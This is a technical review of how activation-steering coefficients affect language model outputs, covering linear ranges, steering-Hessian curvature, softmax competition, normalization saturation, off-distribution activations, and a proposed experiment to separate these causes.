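Whether a response looks proportional depends on how researchers measure it. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards personas such as narcissism and measured the probability that the model gave the persona's answer to yes-or-no questions. This probability changed roughly in proportion to the steering coefficient between −1 and 1, then levelled off outside that range. The log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), stayed close to linear from −3 to 3. For two personas based on moral nihilism, they were close to linear only from −1.5 to 1.5.

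The two measures differ because a steady rise in log-odds produces an S-shaped curve in probability. If the probability starts at 50% and each unit of coefficient adds 1 to the log-odds, coefficients of 1, 2 and 3 give probabilities of 73%, 88% and 95%, so the first unit adds 23 percentage points and the third adds 7.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted their curves to averages over many prompts. An average can follow a straight line even if the responses to single prompts don't, so these ranges are weak evidence of how far the vector can be scaled on any one prompt before its effect stops being proportional.

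### A range from three derivatives

*A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, derives a range for a single prompt. Let L(α) be the model's loss on the next token after adding αv to the residual stream. Its first three derivatives at α = 0 are the slope a, the curvature b and the third derivative c. The Taylor expansion is

L(α) ≈ L(0) + aα + ½bα² + ⅙cα³

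The linear prediction is aα. Dividing the sizes of the other two terms by |α| and setting their sum equal to a fraction ε of the slope gives, for a positive α,

|b|α/2 + |c|α²/6 = ε|a|

The solution is the range:

α = [−3|b| + √(9b² + 24ε|a||c|)] / (2|c|)

If c is zero, the range is 2ε|a|/|b|, which has the same form as the quadratic estimate for a single MLP. Each derivative takes about one pass of automatic differentiation.

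For example, suppose only two next tokens are possible and steering adds α to the log-odds of the correct one. If the correct token has probability p, the loss −log p has derivatives a = −(1 − p), b = p(1 − p) and c = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). With p = 0.1, these are −0.9, 0.09 and 0.072. At the post's default tolerance of 0.5, the equation becomes 0.045α + 0.012α² = 0.45, which gives an estimated range of 4.5. The table compares this estimate with the true range.

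| Starting probability | Sign of coefficient | Range without cubic term | Range with cubic term | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | positive | 10 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | negative | 10 | 4.5 | unlimited |
| 0.9 | positive | 1.1 | 0.90 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | negative | 1.1 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

Omitting the cubic term matters most in the first row, where it doubles the predicted range to well beyond the true one. The formula often underestimates the range because it adds the sizes of the two correction terms even when they have opposite signs, as they do for a positive coefficient starting from 0.9.

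In the last row, the formula slightly overstates the range because the terms after the cubic one also add to the error. It can overstate the range by much more. Suppose the loss equals the output of one GELU neuron whose pre-activation starts at 2. The third derivative happens to be zero there and the curvature is small, so the formula gives a range of 10. But the neuron switches off as its pre-activation falls, and the true downward range is 3.7. The formula gives a local estimate and not a guarantee, because three derivatives at the starting point cannot show how the curvature changes further along the path.

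Doubling the length of v halves the range, measured in units of the coefficient, because a doubles, b grows fourfold and c grows eightfold.

### Testing the range formula

The post tests the formula on eight models: three Qwen 2.5 models, Gemma 2 2B, two Pythia models and two small Mamba models, which are not transformers. For each model, it uses 120 inputs, seven methods of finding directions and a baseline of random directions. It then compares the predicted range with the measured range, which is the largest coefficient at which the response still passes a linearity test.

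The predicted and measured ranges correlated at 0.49 to 0.80, depending on the model. The formula therefore accounts for between a quarter and two thirds of the variation in measured ranges among examples where the test could resolve a range. The correlation doesn't show that the predicted ranges are the right size, since predictions that were all ten times too long could still correlate perfectly.

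Part of the agreement may come from the slope alone, because a small slope shortens both ranges. On Gemma, a fit with all three derivatives did better than one with only the slope. The Pythia and Mamba models had too few samples to show the same gain.

The post divides the data into 43 cells, each combining a model, a layer and a method of finding directions. At a steering coefficient of 1, the response in the median cell failed the linearity test on 92% of inputs, and the cells ranged from 52% to 100%. A wider summary over all eight models gives a median of 89%.

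The size of this step is unclear. In the post, a coefficient of 1 means adding the direction once, but the post doesn't give the directions' lengths, and it links to code and proofs rather than to a paper. If a direction has length 1, adding it once to the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B gives a relative step size of 0.1% to 0.3%, based on the stream lengths given earlier. If it is a raw difference between two mean activations, like the vectors in *FearCaut-Qwen*, the relative step size could be about 14%. A 92% failure rate would be surprising for the smaller step, but much less so for the larger one.

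The result also seems to conflict with the straight lines that Bigelow and colleagues found up to a coefficient of 3. The two studies use vectors of different lengths. Bigelow and colleagues also average log-odds over many prompts, while the other study tests the loss on single inputs. Either using log-odds or averaging over prompts could make a response that fails a linearity test look straight.

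The post also tested attribution patching at a coefficient of 1. In the three model families with a clear enough signal, the gradient-based linear prediction was only 23% to 47% of the true effect. The true effect therefore exceeded the prediction by 113% to 335%. In the two-token example, by contrast, saturation makes the linear prediction too large for positive coefficients.

### Steering that works outside the range

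A short linear range would be a serious problem if steering worked only inside it. A test in the post used SAEBench's unlearning benchmark, which requires a model to forget dangerous knowledge while keeping its general abilities above a set minimum. The standard method steers the model along ten "forget" directions with one fixed multiplier. The test replaced this multiplier with the computed range, at several tolerances.

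At every tolerance, the replacement removed less of the dangerous knowledge than the fixed multiplier did and pushed general ability below the floor. The fixed multiplier, which met both goals, was 3.1 times the computed range at the loosest tolerance and 53.7 times at the tightest. The next larger multiplier tested, about eight times as large, also pushed general ability below the floor.

Oddly, the smaller pushes did more damage to general ability. This may be because the computed range varies between inputs and directions, so some pushes may have been much larger than the typical one. Either way, the computed range was a poor guide to the best coefficient. The size of the mismatch also depends on the tolerance, since tightening the tolerance shrank the range 17-fold without changing which coefficients worked.

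Unlearning doesn't require a steering vector's effect to be proportional to its coefficient. To forget a fact, the model only has to stop producing it, so a large coefficient that overwhelms the relevant computation may work better than a small one with a predictable effect. Similarly, someone who steers a model towards a cheerful tone rarely needs twice the coefficient to produce twice the cheerfulness.

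Raj chooses a layer by how much steering there changes the target behaviour, then chooses a coefficient that keeps losses on three general benchmarks within a budget of 0.01, 0.03 or 0.05. This defines the usable range without reference to linearity, so a vector can pass the test when scaled far beyond its linear range, or fail it when scaled well within that range.

The computed range did better in a second test, on steering a chat model towards evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, chose the adaptive coefficient over the strongest fixed one for both effect and coherence on 37 of 45 prompts. But the count fell to 21 when Mistral 7B was the judge and to 29 when the steered model judged its own outputs. The fixed coefficient was also aggressive, so the comparison doesn't show that the computed range beats a well-tuned fixed coefficient.

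The linear range helps determine what conclusions a steering experiment can support. Within this range, a researcher can use the gradient along the steering direction to explain the effect and predict what half the coefficient would do. Outside it, the effect is still real, but the gradient no longer explains its size, and researchers need to test coefficients between those already tested.

### The steering Hessian

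The curvature b describes one direction at a time. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, study all directions at once. Their loss is the negative log-probability of a target token that signals the desired behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. The steering Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of this loss with respect to the steering vector v, averaged over prompts:

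H = ∇²L(v)

For a unit vector u and the Hessian H, uᵀHu is the curvature of the average loss along u. The eigenvectors of H with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value are the "sharp" directions, and those with the smallest are the "flat" ones. H would have about 13 to 17 million entries for these models, so Azizi and colleagues estimate a few dozen eigenvalues from Hessian-vector products on 12 prompts.

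H measures the curvature of the loss at a coefficient of 1, so it describes how the loss responds to small changes in a steering vector already in use. The range formula needs the curvature at a coefficient of 0, where steering starts, and the two curvatures can differ if the vector is long.

The chain rule splits H into two parts:

H = α² · average of [JᵀSJ + Σⱼ (pⱼ − yⱼ)∇²zⱼ]

Here zⱼ is the logit of token j, pⱼ is its probability, and yⱼ is 1 for the target token and 0 for the others. J is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the steered activation, and S = diag(p) − ppᵀ is the curvature that the softmax adds to the loss. The first part, the Gauss-Newton term, contains only first derivatives of the network. The second part contains the curvature of the logits, which includes the effects of later MLPs, attention layers and normalization.

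Azizi and colleagues used the condition number to measure how uneven the curvature is. This is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, again ignoring sign. They tested three models on four tasks at three layers each, for a total of 36 conditions. The table gives the lowest and highest values across the three layers.

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 50–70 | 58–1,279 | 75–880 |
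| Correcting misconceptions | 71–250 | 372–3,727 | 121–220 |
| Respectful replies | 51–148 | 88–504 | 358–1,242 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 143–673 | 462–1,990 | 253–320 |

The exact condition numbers mean little because they depend on how many iterations the estimation runs. For refusal at layer 10 of Qwen, the condition number rose from 766 after 20 iterations to 1,488 after 80, as the algorithm found smaller eigenvalues. The largest eigenvalues are more reliable, and the results still show that some directions are far more curved than others.

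If the logits respond linearly, linear ranges differ by only the square root of the condition number. A direction that moves the logits ten times as fast has ten times the slope and a hundred times the curvature, so its linear range is a tenth as long. In this simple model, condition numbers of 50 to 3,727 correspond to ranges that differ by factors of about 7 to 61.

### Removing the sharpest directions

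Azizi and colleagues propose removing the component of a steering vector that lies along the 15 sharpest directions. This component accounts for only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, so the cleaned vector points in almost the same direction as the original (cosine above 0.974) and is less than 3% shorter.

They report that the removal lowers the curvature along the vector by a factor of 1.7 to 12, with a median of 4. But this factor is the largest eigenvalue divided by the 16th largest, so it compares the highest curvature any vector could have before the removal with the highest it could have afterwards. If 95% or more of the original vector's squared length lies outside the sharp directions, its curvature before the removal is far below the maximum used in that comparison.

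Suppose the sharp directions have an eigenvalue of 4 and contain 5% of the vector's squared length. If all the other directions have an eigenvalue of 1, removing the sharp directions lowers the curvature along the vector from 1.15 to 1, or by 13%. If the others have an eigenvalue of 0.01, the curvature falls from 0.21 to 0.01, a factor of 21. Neither reduction matches the ratio of the eigenvalues, which is 4 in the first case and 400 in the second. Computing vᵀHv before and after the removal would give the actual change, and takes two Hessian-vector products.

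The behavioural results are stronger. When the models wrote whole responses, the cleaned vector beat the original in all 25 conditions. For example, a vector meant to strengthen refusal in Qwen lowered the refusal rate from 78% to 36–44%, while the cleaned version raised it to 88–98%. Reversing the original vector worked less well than cleaning it.

Removing sharp directions from a steering vector has a different effect from removing the directions in which activations vary most. In a test on Qwen, the high-variance directions overlapped with the sharp ones about as little as two random sets would, and removing the high-variance directions made steering worse. Removing too many sharp directions can also weaken steering. With 25 of them removed, Llama was less likely to correct misconceptions than with the original vector.

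A separate test steered with only the sharp component, scaled up to the length of the original vector. By Azizi and colleagues' measure, this steered the wrong way on 53% to 100% of inputs. Randomly chosen components also steered the wrong way on 60% to 86% of inputs in most conditions, so only the higher rates distinguish the sharp component. The scaling matters too, because it makes a component with 1% to 5% of the original vector's squared length about 4.5 to 10 times as long.

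None of these tests shows that the cleaned vector has a longer linear range. Azizi and colleagues tried ten coefficients from 0.25 to 5, but averaged the wrong-way rates over them instead of checking whether the effect grew in proportion to the coefficient. They also scored the written responses at coefficients of 3 and 5, although they had estimated the Hessian at 1. They acknowledge that higher-order terms may dominate at large coefficients.

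### Loss curvature and MLP curvature

The two-token example contains no MLP. Steering changes the log-odds by exactly α, but the loss has a linear range as short as 0.88. The loss's curvature comes entirely from converting logits to probabilities and taking the logarithm.

The Gauss-Newton split makes this general. Let zⱼ′ and zⱼ″ be the first and second derivatives of logit j along the steering direction. The curvature of the loss on target token y is then

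b = Var(z′) + [mean(z″) − z_y″]

where the variance and the mean run over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The variance is the Gauss-Newton part. It is positive whenever steering raises some possible tokens' logits faster than others, which it must do to change the output at all. If every later layer were linear, the part in brackets would disappear and the variance would remain.

Curvature in the network can make the loss closer to linear. Suppose there are two tokens, the target has a probability of 0.5, and its log-odds have a slope of 2 and a curvature of 0.4. The softmax contributes 1.0 to the loss's curvature b and the network contributes −0.2, for a total of 0.8. Making every MLP, attention layer and normalization step linear would raise the loss's curvature to 1.0.

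Azizi and colleagues expect the Gauss-Newton part to dominate the steering Hessian. If it does, the sharp directions are mainly those in which the logits respond strongly, and a strong response can still be linear. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) also keeps only the Gauss-Newton part when it analyzes a network's parameters, assuming that the trained model is nearly certain of its prediction. But in the two-token case, certainty shrinks the Gauss-Newton part and the network part by the same factor, 1 − p, so it doesn't make the network part relatively smaller.

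*Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* defines the "GN-Gap", which measures the size of what the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian leaves out and could be used to settle the question. A large gap would not show that the MLP's activation function is responsible. Normalization and the multiplication in gated layers also contribute to the gap, so switching to ReLU would not remove it.

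Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse a theoretical model of steering that has no MLP, attention or normalization, so each logit changes in exact proportion to the steering coefficient. They prove that the probability of most tokens still rises to a peak and then falls as the coefficient increases, which shows that the softmax alone can produce this behaviour.

A steering vector's effect on a token's probability can stop being proportional to the coefficient even when every logit changes linearly with it. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and each unit of coefficient adds 0, 1 and 2 to their respective logits. At a coefficient of 2.25, the second token's probability rises from 9% to 32%. Doubling the coefficient to 4.5 brings it back to 9%, because the third token's probability has risen to 90%.

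The average loss behaves differently again. If the model's probabilities match the true frequencies of the tokens, steering raises the loss on some tokens and lowers it on others, and the slopes cancel exactly. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the average loss then has no linear term and starts out as

½ · Var(z′) · α²

averaged over contexts. In the two-token case with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the slopes are −0.1 and +0.9, which average to zero, and the average loss rises by about 0.045α². Doubling a small coefficient therefore roughly quadruples the damage. They found this U-shape around zero in all eleven language models they tested, using a million tokens of web text.

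The linear range of such an average is zero at any tolerance below 100%, no matter how linear the network is. On a single prompt, the slope is rarely exactly zero, but it is small when the model already assigns high probability to the correct token. This could be one reason the gradient estimates in the LessWrong study captured less than half of the true effect.

Neither that study nor the steering Hessian isolates the error of an MLP, because both use derivatives of a loss computed after all the later layers and the softmax. The Mamba results support this, since those models have no separate MLP layers and most of their curvature must come from other sources.

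To measure how much of the departure from proportionality comes from the MLPs, a researcher could replace each MLP after the steering point with its linear approximation, m(x) + Jδ, computed on the unsteered prompt, and leave attention, normalization and the softmax unchanged. The researcher would then steer both versions of the model with the same vector and compare their logit differences at each coefficient.

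## What large steering coefficients do to a model's output

As the steering coefficient grows beyond the range where its effect is proportional to the coefficient, the target trait usually gets stronger, peaks and then fades, while the text becomes steadily less coherent. This pattern has at least four possible explanations, and most of the evidence fits more than one of them.

### The typical pattern

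Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including pirate speech, double spacing, deception and imitations of Marie Curie. They added each steering vector at layer 15 with coefficients from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers for the target behaviour, coherence and relevance to the question. Behaviour scores peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and were close to zero at the largest coefficients.

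Personas and formatting habits had the highest peaks in this sweep, while personality traits and misaligned behaviours peaked lower and declined sooner as the coefficient grew. A few formatting and style traits kept gaining from stronger steering. This ranking may not be reliable, because when Bas and Novak compared steering with prompting, steered personality traits averaged 90.8 out of 100 and steered personas only 67.1.

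The usable coefficient also depends on how many examples go into the vector. For a vegan persona, vectors built from few examples peaked at lower coefficients than vectors built from many. A likely reason is that a larger coefficient multiplies the noise in a vector as well as the useful part, and averaging over ten times as many examples cuts the noise to about a third.

Coherence can collapse over a narrow range of steering coefficients. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B at layers 0 to 15 and counted a response as coherent if a judge model scored it above 50 out of 100.

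| Coefficient | Coherent responses, out of 313 | Mean coherence score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 | 94.05 |
| 3 | 63 | 26.43 |
| 5 | 4 | 4.30 |

At a coefficient of 3, one response began with the same formatting marker four times in a row.

Some behaviours change in other ways as the coefficient grows. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tested steering on five traits of an AI agent. Autonomy and deference grew with the coefficient until a sudden collapse. Eagerness to use tools got worse at intermediate coefficients, then settled into a new stable behaviour at high ones. For the other two traits, steering suppressed the agent's habit of asking the user questions without producing a new behaviour.

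A falling trait score doesn't necessarily mean that the model favours the trait less, because a judge can't easily detect a trait such as cheerfulness in a string of formatting markers. Two studies used measurements that don't need coherent text. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that a model gives to two prewritten answers, one with the trait and one with its opposite. The log-odds between them rose in a straight line, bent and then levelled off. Taimeskhanov and colleagues asked their judge to accept any word related to the trait, even in a nonsensical sentence, and their curves also mostly rose and levelled off. Much of the fall in ordinary trait scores therefore probably comes from the text breaking down.

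### Why coefficients don't carry over between studies

The same coefficient can give very different relative step sizes, because steering vectors and residual streams differ in length. Bas and Novak used coefficients up to 20, while Taimeskhanov and colleagues used coefficients up to 200 with raw vectors and 2,000 with vectors of length 1.

The effect also depends on how many layers are steered. Cao and colleagues added a vector at each of sixteen layers, and the residual stream carries each addition forward. If the vectors were identical and the layers didn't respond to them, the total step would be sixteen times as long as one addition. In another test on the same model, a coefficient of 3 at only four layers left all 313 responses coherent, although that test's vectors came from different training data.

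Models also respond differently to the same steering method. In *Model vs. User* (2026), a Qwen model's text was already degraded at a coefficient of 2. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's coherence dropped sharply between 3 and 4, while a 70-billion-parameter one became less coherent gradually. One steering effect in the Qwen model shrank from 0.75 at a coefficient of 3 to 0.36 at 5.

The coefficient a model tolerates can also depend on the steering vector. The 35-billion-parameter model tolerated a coefficient of 3 with its autonomy vector but collapsed at 3 with its deference vector. The deference vector was 2.7 times as long, so length alone could explain the difference. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* concludes that direction matters as well as size, which may be true, but this comparison doesn't show it.

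*Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) tested steps of 5% to 50% of the stream's mean length and found that coherence fell at the higher values. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng et al., 2026) found that a steering vector often had to be about as long as the activation, or longer. For a step as long as the activation and perpendicular to it, linearizing the normalization alone gives an error of 41%.

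### Competition between tokens

A softmax makes all token probabilities add up to 1, so one token's probability can rise only if others fall. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed a model without MLPs, in which one matrix turns a context vector directly into logits.

Their steering vector is the mean context vector for texts that show a concept minus the mean for texts that don't. For each token z, let M(z) be its average log-probability after the texts with the concept minus its average after the others. If the model has learned the training probabilities perfectly, steering with coefficient α changes the probability p(z) to

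p_α(z) = p(z)e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)e^(αM(z′))

where the sum runs over all tokens z′. The slope of its logarithm is

d log p_α(z)/dα = M(z) − M̄(α)

where M̄(α) is the average of M over all tokens, weighted by their steered probabilities. Steering moves probability towards tokens with a high M, so M̄ keeps rising. A token's probability rises while M̄ is below M(z) and falls once M̄ has passed it.

This gives the pattern in their theorem, where most tokens rise in probability to a single peak and then fall. Tokens in the target concept peak later than others. The tokens with the highest M never fall, and those with the lowest M never rise.

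A second theorem covers the whole concept, which the model treats as a set of tokens. The total probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve and never falls. In the earlier three-token example, suppose that the second and third tokens both express the concept:

| Coefficient | Second token | Third token | Whole concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| 2.25 | 32% | 34% | 66% |
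| 4.5 | 9% | 90% | 99% |

Competition between tokens can explain why strongly steered text narrows to a few repeated words, but it can explain a falling trait score only if the judge gives repetitive text a lower score.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked the theorems on eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen3 8B, using twelve concepts. As the steering coefficient increased, the probabilities of most tokens they tracked rose and then fell, while a few kept rising. When they steered toward "joy" with a coefficient of 200, the most likely tokens included "happiness" and "laughter".

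The prediction for whole concepts held less reliably. It often failed when steering was applied at early layers or the concept was harder, such as lying, and sometimes a punctuation mark became the most likely token. One exception arose because the judge counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, which created a false early peak. A stricter judging prompt removed much of that peak.

The tokens that dominated at large coefficients generally had the highest M only when steering was at the final layer. After steering at a middle layer, the remaining layers changed which tokens dominated, so the theorem describes only the last stage of the process.

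### Saturation by normalization

In a transformer, the logits can't keep growing with the coefficient. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as α goes to plus or minus infinity, they approach

W · norm(±v)

where v is the steering vector, norm is the final normalization and W is the matrix that turns the result into logits. The residual stream carries αv to the end of the model, where it outweighs the bounded outputs of the later layers, so the contribution of the prompt vanishes.

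This predicts that the effect of steering levels off, that every prompt ends up with the same next-token probabilities, and that more than one token can stay likely. In the model without normalization, by contrast, nearly all the probability eventually goes to the tokens with the highest M.

The measurements fit the levelling off. In the eleven models, the loss on web text rose as the coefficient moved away from zero in either direction, then stopped rising at large coefficients. Bas and Novak's finding that outputs became less relevant also fits, because an output that no longer depends on the prompt can't answer it.

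However, we can't infer from the limit how the output changes at smaller coefficients. A perpendicular step three times as long as the stream still leaves 32% of the original component in the normalized vector, so a model can produce nonsense while its input still contains a good deal of information about the prompt. Saturation also doesn't imply that the trait weakens, because if the steering vector points towards words that express the trait, those words stay likely in the limit.

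### Neurons opening, closing and multiplying

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) recommends small interventions because its linear formula for steering a gated MLP leaves out the second-order term. In the random-sign estimates, the error reached 10% when the step was 10% to 20% as long as the residual stream vector. Luo and colleagues often needed steps as long as the vector itself, which is far outside that range.

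If MLPs cause the breakdown, it should begin at different coefficients for different prompts, because each prompt leaves a different set of neurons close to switching on or off. The breakdown could also be sudden. The collapse of the autonomy and deference vectors fits this, as do the plateaus in GPT-2 Large that disappeared when researchers froze the MLP outputs.

Repetition can also make generated text collapse suddenly. Once a model starts repeating a word, the repetitions become part of its context and make further repetition more likely. A small change in probabilities can therefore turn a readable answer into a loop, even if every logit changed smoothly.

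The MLP explanation is hard to test with trait scores alone because it is compatible with almost any curve of trait score against steering coefficient. A neuron that becomes active under strong steering might promote the trait, oppose it or affect something unrelated.

### Activations outside the usual region

A model learns to process the activations that its training text produces, which probably fill only a small part of activation space. A large steering coefficient may move activations into a region that the later layers never learned to process.

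Xu and colleagues turn this idea into a formula. They assume that the later layers process a steered activation with a "validity" D between 0 and 1, which falls as the activation leaves the usual region. For a positive coefficient m,

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₊)²/L)^(−p)

where m₊ is the point at which the steered activation meets the usual region, L sets how far it can move from there before validity drops, and p sets how steep the drop is. Negative coefficients have their own three values. The log-odds of the trait are then (am + b)D(m) + c, where a is the direct effect of steering and b and c are constants. A second measure, utility, tracks whether the answer is coherent and does the task. Its log-odds depend on m only through D(m).

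The next table uses m₊ = 0, L = 4, a = 1 and b = c = 0.

| Coefficient m | Validity, p = 1 | Trait log-odds, p = 1 | Trait log-odds, p = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 1.94 |

With p = 1, the formula reproduces the typical pattern, in which the trait rises and then falls while validity only falls. With p = ½, the trait levels off, and with a smaller p it would keep rising.

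For Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the fitted curves explained more than 95% of the variance in most settings. This is weak evidence because the trait formula has up to nine adjustable parameters and the measured curves are smooth. The same fit would be possible if normalization or the MLPs caused the decline, and Xu and colleagues never measured how far the steered activations were from real ones.

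Luo and colleagues tested the idea more directly by trying to move steered activations closer to those that occur on real text. They trained a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into realistic samples, on a billion residual-stream activations. They then added noise to each steered activation and used the diffusion model to remove it. In Llama models with 8 billion parameters, this made the text more fluent at the same strength of the target concept. For an "evil" persona, the corrected model at a coefficient of 3 had the same fluency score as the uncorrected model at 2.

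Diffusion models that had learned the activations better also improved steering more, as we would expect if distance from real activations is part of the problem. But the correction changes both the length and the direction of the vector, so the experiment can't show which change made the text more fluent.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tested steering on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Moving activations along a curved surface fitted to real activations changed the answers smoothly and in order, while moving them in a straight line produced outputs far from the model's normal behaviour. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) tested a transformer whose layers keep only the strongest features of an activation and can therefore discard unfamiliar components. As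 steering became stronger, it lost fluency more slowly than an ordinary transformer, though the two models may differ in other ways that affect this result.

This account is also compatible with the MLP explanation. It concerns which activations cause problems, and those activations could cause them by turning neurons on or off in unusual combinations.

### Changing a vector's length but not its direction

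Ordinary steering changes both the direction and the length of an activation. If the activation starts perpendicular to the steering direction, reaching a cosine of 0.7 with that direction makes it 1.4 times as long. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* separates the two changes by replacing an activation of length r with

y = βr(γs + √(1 − γ²)·u)

where s is the steering direction, u is the direction of the rest of the activation, γ is the chosen cosine with s, and β sets the new length. Changing β leaves the direction of y unchanged.

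The experiments steered seven models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, at a point three quarters of the way through each model. They used four datasets on truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment. At a steering strength of γ = 0.7, raising β from 1.0 to 1.2 cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while scores for the target behaviour changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. The longest vectors tested gave the lowest perplexity in every run at this strength, so the best length may be greater than any tested.

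The result is hard to explain by competition between tokens alone. In the single-matrix model, a β of 1.2 would multiply every logit by 1.2. This would make predictions more confident, which usually raises perplexity when many predictions are wrong.

The text improves when β rises from 1.0 to 1.2, which also counts against the simplest version of the idea that distance from real activations causes the damage. For an activation that starts perpendicular to s, this change increases the distance from the starting point from 0.76 to 0.85 of the activation's original length. But the starting point may not be the nearest realistic activation, so a version of the idea based on distance to the nearest one could still be right.

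Normalization is a better explanation. The next sublayer normalizes the length of its input, so its output is the same for both values of β. When β is 1.2, this output is added to a longer vector and turns it less. For example, an output half as long as the original stream and perpendicular to it turns the stream by 27 degrees when β is 1.0 and by 23 degrees when β is 1.2. The longer vector may therefore preserve more information about the context when later layers respond to steering. Those responses could still come from MLP neurons, so the experiment doesn't rule out the MLP explanation.

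Increasing β scales the steered concept and everything else in the vector equally, so the concept's share of the vector doesn't change. This weakens the study's suggestion that a longer vector has more capacity for other information.

In the same study, shrinking each activation back to its original length made little difference with ordinary steering at one fixed coefficient. This is hard to reconcile with a strong effect of length.

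### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A researcher could steer a model with a range of coefficients, then repeat the runs while replacing the outputs of one type of component with their linear predictions. Each prediction would use the Jacobian from the unsteered run, as in the MLP test described earlier.

| Component replaced | Expected result if it is the main cause |
|---|---|
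| MLPs | Logits stay proportional for longer, and sudden jumps disappear |
| Normalization | Logits stop levelling off, and outputs still depend on the prompt |
| Attention | Logits stay proportional for longer, but jumps caused by MLPs remain |
| All three | Logits are exactly proportional, so only the softmax can make a token's probability rise and fall |

The softmax doesn't need a replacement, because comparing logits with probabilities already reveals its effect.

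Replacing one component at a time with a linear version could miss a cause. If normalization and the MLPs can each make the effect level off, replacing only one will seem to change little, so the researcher should also test versions in which only one type of component remains nonlinear. Making normalization linear also lets the inputs to the MLPs grow without limit. A gated MLP's output can then grow with the square of the step size, so the text might get worse even if normalization had contributed to the original damage.

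A steered model soon writes different words from the unsteered model, so the original run has no activations for them. One solution is to score the same prewritten texts at every coefficient. Another is to run the unsteered model on the steered text after each new token and compute new Jacobians at the resulting activations.

Distance from real activations needs a separate test because it isn't a component. A researcher could choose pairs of steps with the same length and the same predicted effect on the logits, where one step ends near real activations and the other ends far from them. If distance matters, the step that ends far away should damage the output more. If making the MLPs linear removes this difference, the MLPs are responsible for it.

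No published study seems to have run this set of comparisons. The closest is *What Drives Representation Steering?* by Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026). They found that freezing all attention scores reduced the performance of refusal steering by only 8.83%, and that the most important connections led mainly to attention values, MLPs and the output layer. But they froze parts of the model at a chosen steering strength instead of replacing them with linear predictions over a range of coefficients. Their results show which components steering depends on, but not which ones make its effect level off or the text break down.
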